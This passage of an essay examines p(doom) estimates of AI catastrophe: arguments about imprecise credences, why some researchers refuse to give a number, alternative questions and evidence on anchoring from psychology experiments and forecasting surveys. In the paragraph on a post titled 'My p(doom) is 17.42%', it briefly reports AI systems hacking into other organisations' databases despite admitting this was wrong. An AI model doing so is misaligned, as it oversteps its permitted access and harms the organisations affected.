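Bet A is worth taking at any probability below 60 percent and bet B at any probability above 40, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one of them. For someone with a range of 10 to 90 percent, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so it seems reasonable to decline each one. That person then gets nothing, despite knowing that taking both bets would bring a certain £5.

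Elga argues that betting according to the midpoint of the range, which is 50 percent here, defeats the purpose of having a range. A ticket that pays £100 if it wins would then be worth exactly £50, and anyone who distrusts an exact credence should equally distrust an exact price.

If refusing bet A narrowed the person's range to 60 to 90 percent, they would then accept B, but they would have changed their opinion without evidence. By the same reasoning, someone unsure about rain would have to become confident of it after happening to put on a poncho. A person could instead plan to accept B after refusing A, and then stick to the plan. Elga imagines Sally, who is in this position. When she is offered B, its possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she was offered A earlier. If she cares only about money, it is unclear why the earlier offer should matter.

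Some defenders of imprecise credences say that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga concedes that he has no further argument against them and asks his readers to vividly imagine someone who refuses both. Others think he overlooked a workable rule. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga does not establish his claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that a certain kind of rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum.

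For example, suppose Omar follows a cautious rule of judging each option by its lowest average gain anywhere in his range, and thinks ahead. If he takes bet A, he will want B as well, because the pair guarantees £5 while A alone could be worth minus £7.50. If he refuses A, he will refuse B too and end up with nothing. He prefers £5 to nothing, so he takes both. But under the same rule, he would pay not to look at White's coin.

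The disagreement may also be more about decisions than beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article includes the reply that a similar argument would also support implausible conclusions. For example, a person may be unable to rank two careers that differ in many ways, and a series of choices between such options can go wrong in the same way, but few people would conclude that every pair of careers must have an exact ranking.

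So Elga's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. It makes a good case against carelessly refusing both bets, but a person can avoid doing that without having a single credence. And even if he is right that a perfectly rational person would have some exact credence, he doesn't say that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one. A credence of 15, 50 or 85 percent would stop Omar from refusing both bets, so the argument gives him no reason to choose 50.

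### Must everyone go with a best guess?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends imprecise credences on grounds that don't depend on betting. When someone asks whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, he thinks the right answer is sometimes "none of the above". He is asking whether the belief itself has to be a single number, not whether a person who privately believes 40 percent should report 35 to 45 percent out of modesty.

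His main example is a person trying to decide whether efforts to pause AI development would lower or raise the risk of existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up. It might also come too early to help, or restrain careful developers while reckless ones carried on. After a lot of thought, the person can't say which effect is more likely, but the arguments on each side don't seem equally strong either.

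A small piece of evidence shows how having no idea which effect is more likely differs from considering the two exactly equally likely. Suppose a person gives some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, and its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000. Somebody who considered the two effects exactly equally likely should now lean towards the pause. DiGiovanni thinks a person who had no idea before could reasonably still have no idea. The new signatures shift every probability in that person's range a little, but not enough for all of them to favour the pause.

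DiGiovanni argues against averaging the committee's opinions, because each member stands for one way of weighing the arguments and the person has already said that they can't tell which way is best. The same doubts would apply to any weights used in the average. He allows that people forced to choose a number might have a favourite. But that number needn't be what they believe, and intuition can mislead people in unfamiliar fields.

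DiGiovanni and Lewis disagree partly about how far a good forecasting record on some questions justifies trust on others. Lewis argues that precise guesses about hard geopolitical questions beat chance, which gives people some reason to trust similar guesses elsewhere. DiGiovanni answers that superforecasters have no record on the far future, and quotes Tetlock's view that nobody has shown they can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the very obvious. This is a fair limit on the argument from track records, but it doesn't show that precise guesses about AI are worthless. A p(doom) for the next five years may also be closer to ordinary forecasting than one for the next five centuries.

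An imprecise credence replaces one arbitrary number with two, and it is hard to say why a range should run from 10 to 90 percent rather than from 12 to 87. DiGiovanni accepts that the exact ends are arbitrary and that the underlying belief is vaguer than any interval, but he still thinks a range involves less arbitrary choice than one number does. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, so Clifton concludes that the real question is how imprecise a belief should be. But the eight digits might be silly only because people can't examine their own minds that finely. Joyce and his allies make a stronger claim, that the evidence would not justify eight digits even for a person with unlimited powers of thought.

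People with very wide ranges may also get little help from them in choosing what to do. Under the rule DiGiovanni treats as the natural starting point, a person should prefer one action to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. This rule easily rules out walking blindly into traffic. But when the value of a choice depends on the far future, the rule can permit almost anything, and a person then has to choose on other grounds, such as a duty not to do harm. Some philosophers take this as proof that such wide ranges are a mistake. DiGiovanni thinks it would be motivated reasoning to change one's beliefs because they make decisions harder.

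He offers the pause only as an illustration, and doesn't insist that people should suspend judgement even about that. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because Lewis grants, in a remark DiGiovanni quotes, that indeterminacy seems rational if a person's uncertainty really is a set of probabilities, the person has no idea which are more plausible, and those probabilities lead to different answers.

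### An honest "10 to 90 percent"

A researcher who gives a range of 10 to 90 percent but finds some parts of it more plausible than others has a best guess, and should normally share it. The range can still accompany the guess to show how far it might move. A listener learns much more from "10 to 90, but 30 if I had to pick" than from "10 to 90", and the researcher loses nothing by adding the guess.

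If the researcher truly has no such sense, a listener who writes down 50 percent has made up an opinion for them, because averaging requires weights and the researcher hasn't supplied any. A listener who needs a number can choose some weights, but the result is the listener's own credence. The researcher can still be pressed to pick one number, and might say 30 percent without believing it in the way that Priya believes 50.

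It is hard to reward people for being honest about such ranges. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is 70 percent does best by reporting it honestly, with an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 90 percent. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no scoring rule rewards honesty in this way for imprecise probabilities in general. A tournament that accepted ranges therefore couldn't guarantee that each forecaster's best strategy was to report their honest range. This is a practical argument for asking forecasters for single numbers, but it doesn't show that they all have one in mind.

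An interviewer can use coin flips to test whether a researcher has a single credence they are unsure of or an imprecise one. This doesn't require a bet that would have to be paid after a catastrophe. The interviewer first asks whether an existential catastrophe is more likely than a fair coin landing heads. A researcher whose credence is 50 percent will say that the two are equally likely. If the interviewer then swaps the fair coin for one that lands heads 55 percent of the time, that researcher should say that heads is more likely, however unsure they were of the 50 percent. A researcher with an imprecise credence of 10 to 90 percent will be unable to compare catastrophe with either coin, or even with one that lands heads 80 percent of the time.

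## Why do some researchers refuse to give a number?

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. He also thought that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces this reply and adds that Nanda generally hates the question.

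Nanda does have opinions about the risk. In a comment on *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he rejected both the book's title and its thesis. He is presumably well short of certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so readers can guess at a loose upper bound on his probability even though he hasn't given one.

### Low confidence

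Low confidence seems a weak reason for refusing, because a speaker can follow Lewis's advice and give a number while saying how unsure they are of it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, did this years earlier. In an interview, he had put the chance that AI would turn out fine at 90 percent, counting only the danger of AI systems working against people. In a comment on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he warned readers not to take the number too seriously. At another time of day, or with a slightly different question, he might have said 80 or 95 percent, but he doubted that he would have said 70 or 99. That amounts to a risk of 10 percent, with a rough range of 5 to 20 that still rules out many other answers.

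Some people's answers vary more widely than this, and Leike said that his depended mostly on his mood. But a researcher whose answer changes from day to day can still give the range, which is more informative than refusing to answer.

Nanda's objection to the habit of asking is harder to answer. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said that safety researchers love to ask exactly how a line of research will lead to good outcomes, but that predicting the future is pretty hard. People who listen to a long interview like that one can learn how he thinks about the risk, so they lose little if he doesn't share a ten-second guess at its probability, and might even gain if that guess would otherwise have become the headline.

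*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a reply to critics of the term, points out that most people have no idea how worried researchers in the field are. People who have never heard the arguments can learn from an honest answer to "How likely is AI to kill everyone?" that the arguments deserve attention. If an expert refuses to answer, they may guess that the danger is slight or too terrible to mention.

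Some people go further than Nanda and say that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless, since nobody can count past cases. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this view in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), saying that people already distinguish "slightly unlikely" from "very unlikely" when they talk about such events, and that percentages are a convenient way to make finer distinctions of the same kind.

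This is a good reply to the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but neither Nanda nor Yudkowsky, who has written about subjective probability for years, made that claim. Speakers can make their numbers clearer by defining their terms first, though a guest who has to answer quickly rarely gets the chance. Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he listed his views after someone misinterpreted them. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

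### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's complaint is about the whole practice. He wrote on X that he had spent two decades yelling at people near him to stop trading made-up "AI timelines", meaning forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, people invented p(doom) to trade instead. He gave five objections, which in paraphrase are:

1. A useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do.
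2. People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how things work.
3. Forcing an intuition into a number may damage the intuition.
4. Most people have never had the basic training they would need to express such a number meaningfully.
5. People use the number as a kind of astrological sign, which doesn't help them think about the underlying facts.

The physicist Michael Nielsen had raised the point about action in 2023, when he called the concept of a probability of doom badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. A commenter responded that humanity had a 7 percent chance of having anyone alive in 100 years, and a 98 percent chance if all AI research somehow stopped. So he thought that stopping would cut the chance of extinction from 93 percent to 2 percent. A listener learns far more from those two figures than from "93 percent" alone,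 and both are still probabilities. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore at least as good a reason to ask for more numbers as to ask for none.

Another reply is that hardly anyone can change the overall chance of catastrophe by much. If that chance would differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point between a researcher's best and worst possible careers, the researcher may as well treat it as fixed. This argument holds for most individuals, but not for governments, large companies, or anyone trying to persuade them.

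*In partial defence of p(doom)* illustrates the problem, although it defends the term. Its writer's p(doom) is about 80 percent. The other 20 percent comes mostly from the possibility that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. An American official who heard only "80 percent" would not learn that most of the remaining hope depended on the government. A more optimistic researcher's 5 percent could be worse, because it might rest on confidence that governments will step in, yet reassure the officials who would have to do so.

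Two people may also give the same number for outcomes that need quite different policies. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Barnard notes that the two outcomes in his example, killing by machines and a slow loss of power, plausibly call for different measures. Defenders of the number answer that it is only meant to open the conversation. "Why do you believe that?" is an easy next question, and the answer will show whether two people at 50 percent have the same future in mind.

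Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his podcast for their p(doom), concedes that the answer may contain only about one bit of information, separating guests who fall between 10 and 90 percent from those who are confident one way or the other. He finds that worth knowing because more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90 percent and Ball less than 0.1 percent. Shapira thinks these answers largely explain why the two disagreed about policy. He may be right, but views on policy can also influence the estimate, since a person who dislikes regulation has a motive to find the risk small.

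Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. People can improve at this by practising on questions whose answers they soon learn, but most podcast guests have never done so. Refusing to give a number may not solve the problem, because an untrained person who says "unlikely" is making the same kind of judgement in a vaguer form. It's also unclear how much training would help with a catastrophe that nobody has ever forecast successfully. The writer who gives 80 percent admits to being badly calibrated on such questions.

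### Can a number damage the thinking behind it?

The objection to forcing intuitions into numbers dates back to at least 2008, when Yudkowsky published the essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*. He advised people, in most cases, not to invent numerical probabilities by procedures that don't involve numbers. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He gave the example of catching a ball, which people do better by trusting their eyes and hands than by assigning a probability to every spot where it might land.

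The example is persuasive for catching balls, which people practise thousands of times with immediate feedback, but nobody has practised with superintelligence. If the lack of feedback makes a p(doom) unreliable, it should also make people suspicious of the gut feeling behind it.

Yudkowsky describes these intuitions as "pretty rough log-odds". Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps on the scale multiply the odds by the same factor. A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that if these estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten either way, almost any number could mean anything from roughly 0 to 100 percent. King replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds, so an estimate of 10 percent covers about 1 to 50 percent.

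Imprecision matters more for estimates near 50 percent than for very low ones. If the odds could be off by a factor of ten either way, an estimate of 50 percent could mean anything from about 9 to 91 percent, while an estimate of 0.1 percent could mean about 0.01 to 1 percent. So a person with very rough intuitions might struggle to say whether the danger is 30 or 60 percent, but could still sensibly report that it is under 1 percent.

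A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that they had often seen Yudkowsky take this view but had never seen a longer defence of it. They wanted one that addressed the obvious advantages of numbers, such as clarity and the ability to check whether several beliefs are consistent with each other.

In an invented example, Tom says that superintelligence by 2040 is "quite possible", that it would be "unlikely" to cause an existential catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe by 2040 is "a real possibility". These statements sound consistent until he puts numbers on them: 30 percent for superintelligence by 2040, 10 percent for a catastrophe if it arrives, and 15 percent for a catastrophe from superintelligence by 2040. The first two multiply to 3 percent, not 15, so at least one of his numbers has to change. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2008 essay that translating gut feelings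 into probabilities can help people spot inconsistencies, though it may not show them how to fix them.

Another commenter replied that a number, like an average, is a summary that doesn't show what went into it. If two people at a party learn that their averages are both seven, they will probably assume they agree, even if their data have nothing in common. Before they spoke, they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's data. This commenter sometimes works out a probability privately, but values the exercise for what it clarifies and doesn't keep track of the result. The first commenter was sympathetic, but thought it better to teach people how numbers mislead and to combine numbers with detailed scenarios of what might happen.

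Numbers also let people check a forecast later. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* lowers an earlier estimate of the probability that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, partly because AI systems had become much more intelligent over a year and still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. It treats this as fairly weak evidence. The two decimal places in the total are surely false precision, but readers can see which belief changed and argue about whether it should have.

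If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, but people can still score the forecaster's opinions on nearer questions or judge whether the forecaster's confidence was reasonable at the time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes the second approach. It argues that the case for a "fast take-off", a very rapid rise in AI abilities, had significant gaps in the early and mid-2000s, so a very high credence in one would have been unreasonable then. A forecaster who never stated a credence could answer this criticism by saying that theirs wasn't very high.

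### The number as a badge

Several complaints are about how people treat one another after exchanging numbers. One commenter, who has long disliked p(doom), objects that people with high numbers often say it is correct to ignore people with low ones, and vice versa. The commenter calls this "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. A group that drives out its dissenters likewise becomes more uniform, and usually more extreme.

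*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of leading AI companies for their probability of AI catastrophe. If an employee gives less than 1 percent, the writer concludes that they probably don't know the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways", and sometimes explains the situation to them. Many of those employees may indeed be unfamiliar with the arguments, but some will have studied them and found them unconvincing, and the writer can't distinguish the two groups from the number alone.

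King worries that the term "p(doom)" has become a marker of group membership. In his account, people concerned about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, opponents call them "doomers", and some people announce a high number to show that they belong. Opponents can then dismiss the whole group when one member makes a bad argument. He thinks campaigners against climate change and nuclear war did better by leaving explicit probabilities mostly to academics. With a general audience, he would say "It's risky" and first get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60 percent chance of going to a party. King calls all this speculation, based on a lot of arguing on Twitter.

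A commenter called quetzal_rainbow answered that believing AI may well kill everyone marks someone as part of a group far more strongly than using the term does, and is far easier to ridicule. Saying "It's risky" wouldn't avoid the argument about probability either. An opponent will reply that every technology is risky and people are still alive, and it is hard to answer that without saying how likely this particular disaster is. King disagreed because he thinks people react more to familiar phrases than to ideas. Another commenter seemed to support his view, saying that they avoided the label "effective altruist" because of its association with atheism but still wanted to slow AI down.

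Readers may also discuss the number and ignore the reasoning behind it. The commenter who compared numbers to averages leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts for this reason, and expects that if a post includes one, about half of the comments will be about it.

People who listen to one another can also count the same opinion several times. Suppose a well-known researcher says 50 percent. Ben would have said 10 on his own, but he respects the researcher, so he splits the difference and says 30. Chloe would also have said 10, but she hears 50 and 30, splits the difference between her own number and their average of 40, and says 25. A journalist who averages the three answers gets 35 percent, although their independent opinions average about 23. Ben and Chloe each adjusted their answers for a sensible reason, whereas experiments on anchoring measure how people drift towards a number merely because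 they have heard it. Ben and Chloe could avoid the problem by giving their independent impressions separately, as Hinton did. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that such cascades happen but argues that they would happen even if nobody stated a probability.

Nanda and Yudkowsky can't do much about these problems by refusing to give a number. Everyone else will go on exchanging estimates, and the collected estimates will leave out the people most worried about their misuse. Refusing makes more sense as an attempt to change the habit of asking for a number, but then those who refuse have to suggest a better question.

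### A strong view without a number

A commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's objections thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a perfectly reasonable question, and wrote that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate. The commenter found Yudkowsky's refusal especially odd because Yudkowsky is so opinionated on the subject and, in the commenter's view, overconfident.

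The charge has some force. The title of Yudkowsky's book is about as confident as a forecast can be, and readers can reasonably take it to mean a probability above 90 percent. But the title is conditional: it says what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and leaves open whether anybody will. Yudkowsky says people should make conditional claims of this kind, so he is at least consistent about the form. He is withholding his forecast of what humanity will do, and the exact strength of a belief he has openly said is strong.

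He has also encouraged people to think in these terms. In a 2022 post known as "Death with Dignity", he proposed that people measure their efforts by how much they improve humanity's log-odds of survival. A LessWrong user called Orthonormal considers p(doom) a predictable result. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changes in log-odds and at no point tried to give an absolute number. (According to another commenter, people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already asking one another for a p(doom) before it appeared.)

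The distinction is real, but a change in the odds means little to most people without a starting point. If the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, doubling them raises the chance of survival from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If the odds are even, doubling them raises it from 50 to 67 percent. A person choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics would want to know which starting point is closer to the truth. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes the similar point that good estimates of the risk are useful to funders, career advisers and people choosing careers.

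Researchers who work on preventing takeover need more specific probabilities. The commenter who defended the question constantly thinks about what the risk is if AI systems scheme against people, if they don't, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Suppose one project would cut the risk by 10 percentage points with such a lead, and another would cut it by 4 points without one. If the chance of the lead is 20 percent, the first project would cut the risk by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average and the second by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, so the second is the better choice.

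None of this requires a single p(doom), as the commenter says, and the commenter considers conditional probabilities the most valuable ones to discuss. Yudkowsky and the commenter both want claims that are conditional on action, so they disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. They still disagree about whether to put numbers on those claims, and the planner who has to choose between two projects seems to need at least rough numbers.

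### What refusers would ask instead

Instead of asking for a probability, Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One commenter answered that if human-level AI requires models many times larger than today's, they would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If somebody could get there by adapting an existing model for less than 50 million dollars, the commenter thought that perhaps no policy would be enough. This answer shows that the commenter's view depends heavily on the cost of training, which a p(doom) of 70 percent would not show.

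The wording has problems, however. A user called 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since the United Nations, American regulators and the heads of AI laboratories can do very different things. 1a3orn also doubted that the question gets any closer to people's underlying views than p(doom) does, because the answers to both follow from what people already believe about AI. The logic is also awkward, because if any one of several policies would work, none of them is necessary. Another commenter suggested asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" instead.

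A more serious difficulty is that the question leaves a probability unstated. No policy makes extinction impossible, so anyone who answers has to decide how low the risk must be. One commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant a 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent chance. Another remembered him saying that he would accept any solution that got the chance of doom down to 50 percent, but couldn't find the source. Others proposed that the policy should reduce the risk to about that of nuclear war, or far enough that AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority. Somebody else found the complaint unhelpful, arguing that a person who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, and that it's tiresome to reply that a new hinge has only a certain probability of working. But people know enough about doors to be nearly sure that a new hinge will work, which isn't true of AI policies.

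*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests asking separately how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and how likely it is all things considered. The first answer depends mostly on how hard the problem is, while the second also depends on how well humanity will handle it. A researcher who expects governments to slow AI development could answer 70 percent to the first question and 20 percent to the second.

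One commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques. The methods will have changed by the time anyone can build it, possibly for the better, so the first answer may greatly overstate the risk. The commenter also expects somebody to quote the 70 percent as the researcher's forecast of what will actually happen.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to ask more carefully by sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. In both, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the second.

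Someone who thinks that no amount of research could make AI safe might give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second. The two answers can therefore distinguish people who think the danger is great from people who think research would reduce it, which a single p(doom) can't do. But both answers are still probabilities, so they would hardly satisfy someone who objects to putting numbers on such things. In 2023 Bensinger made a chart that captured many more aspects of people's views. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes it as too complex for anything but an occasional, high-effort survey.

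More detailed answers can also be misreported. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within 10 years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in that period. Someone on Twitter then presented the 46 percent as the probability of AI killing everyone.

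A simpler alternative is to ask whether someone expects everyone to be dead within a few decades because of AI. People can answer "probably not" or "it depends on whether governments act" without inventing a number. But a person at 0.1 percent and a person at 30 percent could both truthfully say "probably not". A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, defended p(doom) on similar grounds. Miles said that people by default treat the question as having only two possible answers, which is much worse than arguing over an interval.

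One can also ask what would change someone's p(doom) without asking what it is. Suppose an experiment suggests that good behaviour carries over to more capable models. Gita moves from 90 percent to 75, and Hugo moves from 10 percent to about 3.6. Their p(doom)s are still far apart, but each has divided the odds of catastrophe by three, Gita from 9:1 to 3:1 and Hugo from 1:9 to 1:27. They gave the experiment the same weight, so their disagreement must come from what they believed before the experiment.

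## Does a stated number anchor later judgments?

Anchoring, the pull of a number already heard, could worsen two problems that Nanda and Yudkowsky complain about: off-the-cuff numbers seem too important, and forcing intuitions into numbers damages the intuitions. If a famous researcher says 50 percent, people who would have said 5 percent might drift upwards without noticing, and the researcher might find it hard to rethink the question later.

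### Wheels, distances and dice

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that are African was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an exact estimate. Participants who saw the wheel stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45 percent, and those who saw it stop at 10 gave 25 percent. The number was obviously irrelevant to the question, but a 55-point difference between the anchors still moved the median by 20 points, or 36 percent of the difference.

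People can anchor on their own numbers too. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Yudkowsky gives his readers another task from the 1974 research, guessing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 within five seconds. The median guess in that research was 512, while participants who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. A researcher who starts from a quick first guess at p(doom) could make the same mistake.

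Anchoring has held up in large replications. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated well-known psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found larger anchoring effects than the original studies had. For one question, participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after reading either that it is more than 1,500 miles or that it is less than 6,000 miles. Both statements are true, and people could reasonably have taken them as hints, so not all of this effect is a bias. But listeners may take a p(doom) as a hint too, and Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" has the same form as "more than 1,500 miles". The evidence is weaker for numbers that people notice but don't compare to anything.

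Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* opens with a judge who is unsure what sentence to give and keeps thinking of the prosecutor's demand for 34 months. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a number from a dice roll could also influence sentencing. They had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case, roll loaded dice that always totalled 3 or 9, and consider that number of months as a sentence before choosing their own. The sentences they chose averaged about 5 months after a roll of 3 and about 8 months after a roll of 9.

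The lawyers, however, were judging a case they had just read. An AI researcher who has heard the p(doom) question for years usually has an answer ready, and an anchor might shift that answer much less.

### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked 912 American college graduates recruited online how likely various catastrophes were. The median answer was 2 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 5 percent for extinction from any cause.

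The researchers then went back to the same group and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people had to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause to 1 in 15 million.

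People's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 30 million, which is a third of the chance they gave a baby of becoming president. In a world of 8 billion people, the first estimate implies 160 million deaths on average and the second about 270.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed the result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000, and that examples might help them. To demonstrate, he asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more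 people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

So a reference number can be useful information as well as an anchor. But Rodriguez had some idea of how common allergies are compared with lightning strikes. Someone comparing extinction by AI with lightning has no comparable knowledge to reason from, and nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

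People may also have simply picked a number from the low end of the list. To check, FRI's researchers removed the lowest examples in a further survey, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret this. These people may have had very little sense of the probability, or they may have chosen the lowest number to express that the risk was tiny. Either way, the results don't justify treating 1 in 30 million as the public's true estimate and 2 percent as the error.

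FRI changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so its result can't show how much each mattered. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the research, disagreed about which mattered more. One suspected the format, because people usually see percentages in cases like elections, where the chances are between 5 and 95 percent, and "one in a million" in cases like lotteries. Another thought a list full of tiny probabilities would have the bigger effect. They discussed a sensible test that would show some people the same rare events as percentages and others "1 in X" odds for common events, such as rolling a 5 with a die.

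In three experiments on other unlikely hazards, people's estimates depended heavily on whether they had to answer as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showing them comparable risks didn't reduce the difference. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), some readers also misread the "1 in x" format, taking 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

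Multiple-choice answers have a similar problem. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk, offering them seven probability bands from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Someone who put the risk at 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 4 percent. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, far above the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who could write in any number. Kestin and Soares list the bands as one possible reason for the gap, along with who attends such a talk and an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

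FRI had not tried its list of examples on AI experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when the interview came out. In the forum discussion, an FRI employee guessed that the examples would affect both groups less than they affected the public, since most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public could still change the experts' estimates enormously.

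### Do experts move towards each other's numbers?

A four-month tournament that FRI ran in 2022 provides some evidence on what happens when informed people see one another's estimates. Experts and superforecasters first gave private forecasts and then debated online. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent.

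The experts moved towards the superforecasters, as anchoring would predict, but the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. Karger mentions that arguments and the news at the time could also explain why the experts changed their minds. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out, which makes any change in the medians hard to interpret.

In one exchange in the tournament, an expert based a forecast on the published risk estimates in Toby Ord's book. A superforecaster objected that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and the two made little progress after that.

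FRI then brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

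The sceptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points. An anchoring effect like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment would have moved them 36 percent of the way towards the other group's starting figure, to about 9 percent. This is decent evidence that a number alone has little effect on people with firm views and plenty of time to argue. It is weaker evidence about other people, because FRI chose these participants for how strongly they disagreed.

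People new to the subject may change their estimates more readily. Of the 15 people at the Harvard event who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their probability afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had listened to about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, with Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, arguing that AI is dangerous, so they may have been responding to arguments rather than to any number.

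It is harder to tell whether people anchor on their own earlier answers. At Harvard, 61 percent of respondents chose the same band before and after, which could mean they were sticking to their first answer, weren't convinced, or had changed their minds too little to reach the next band. Some researchers do change their estimates a lot. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier.

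### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

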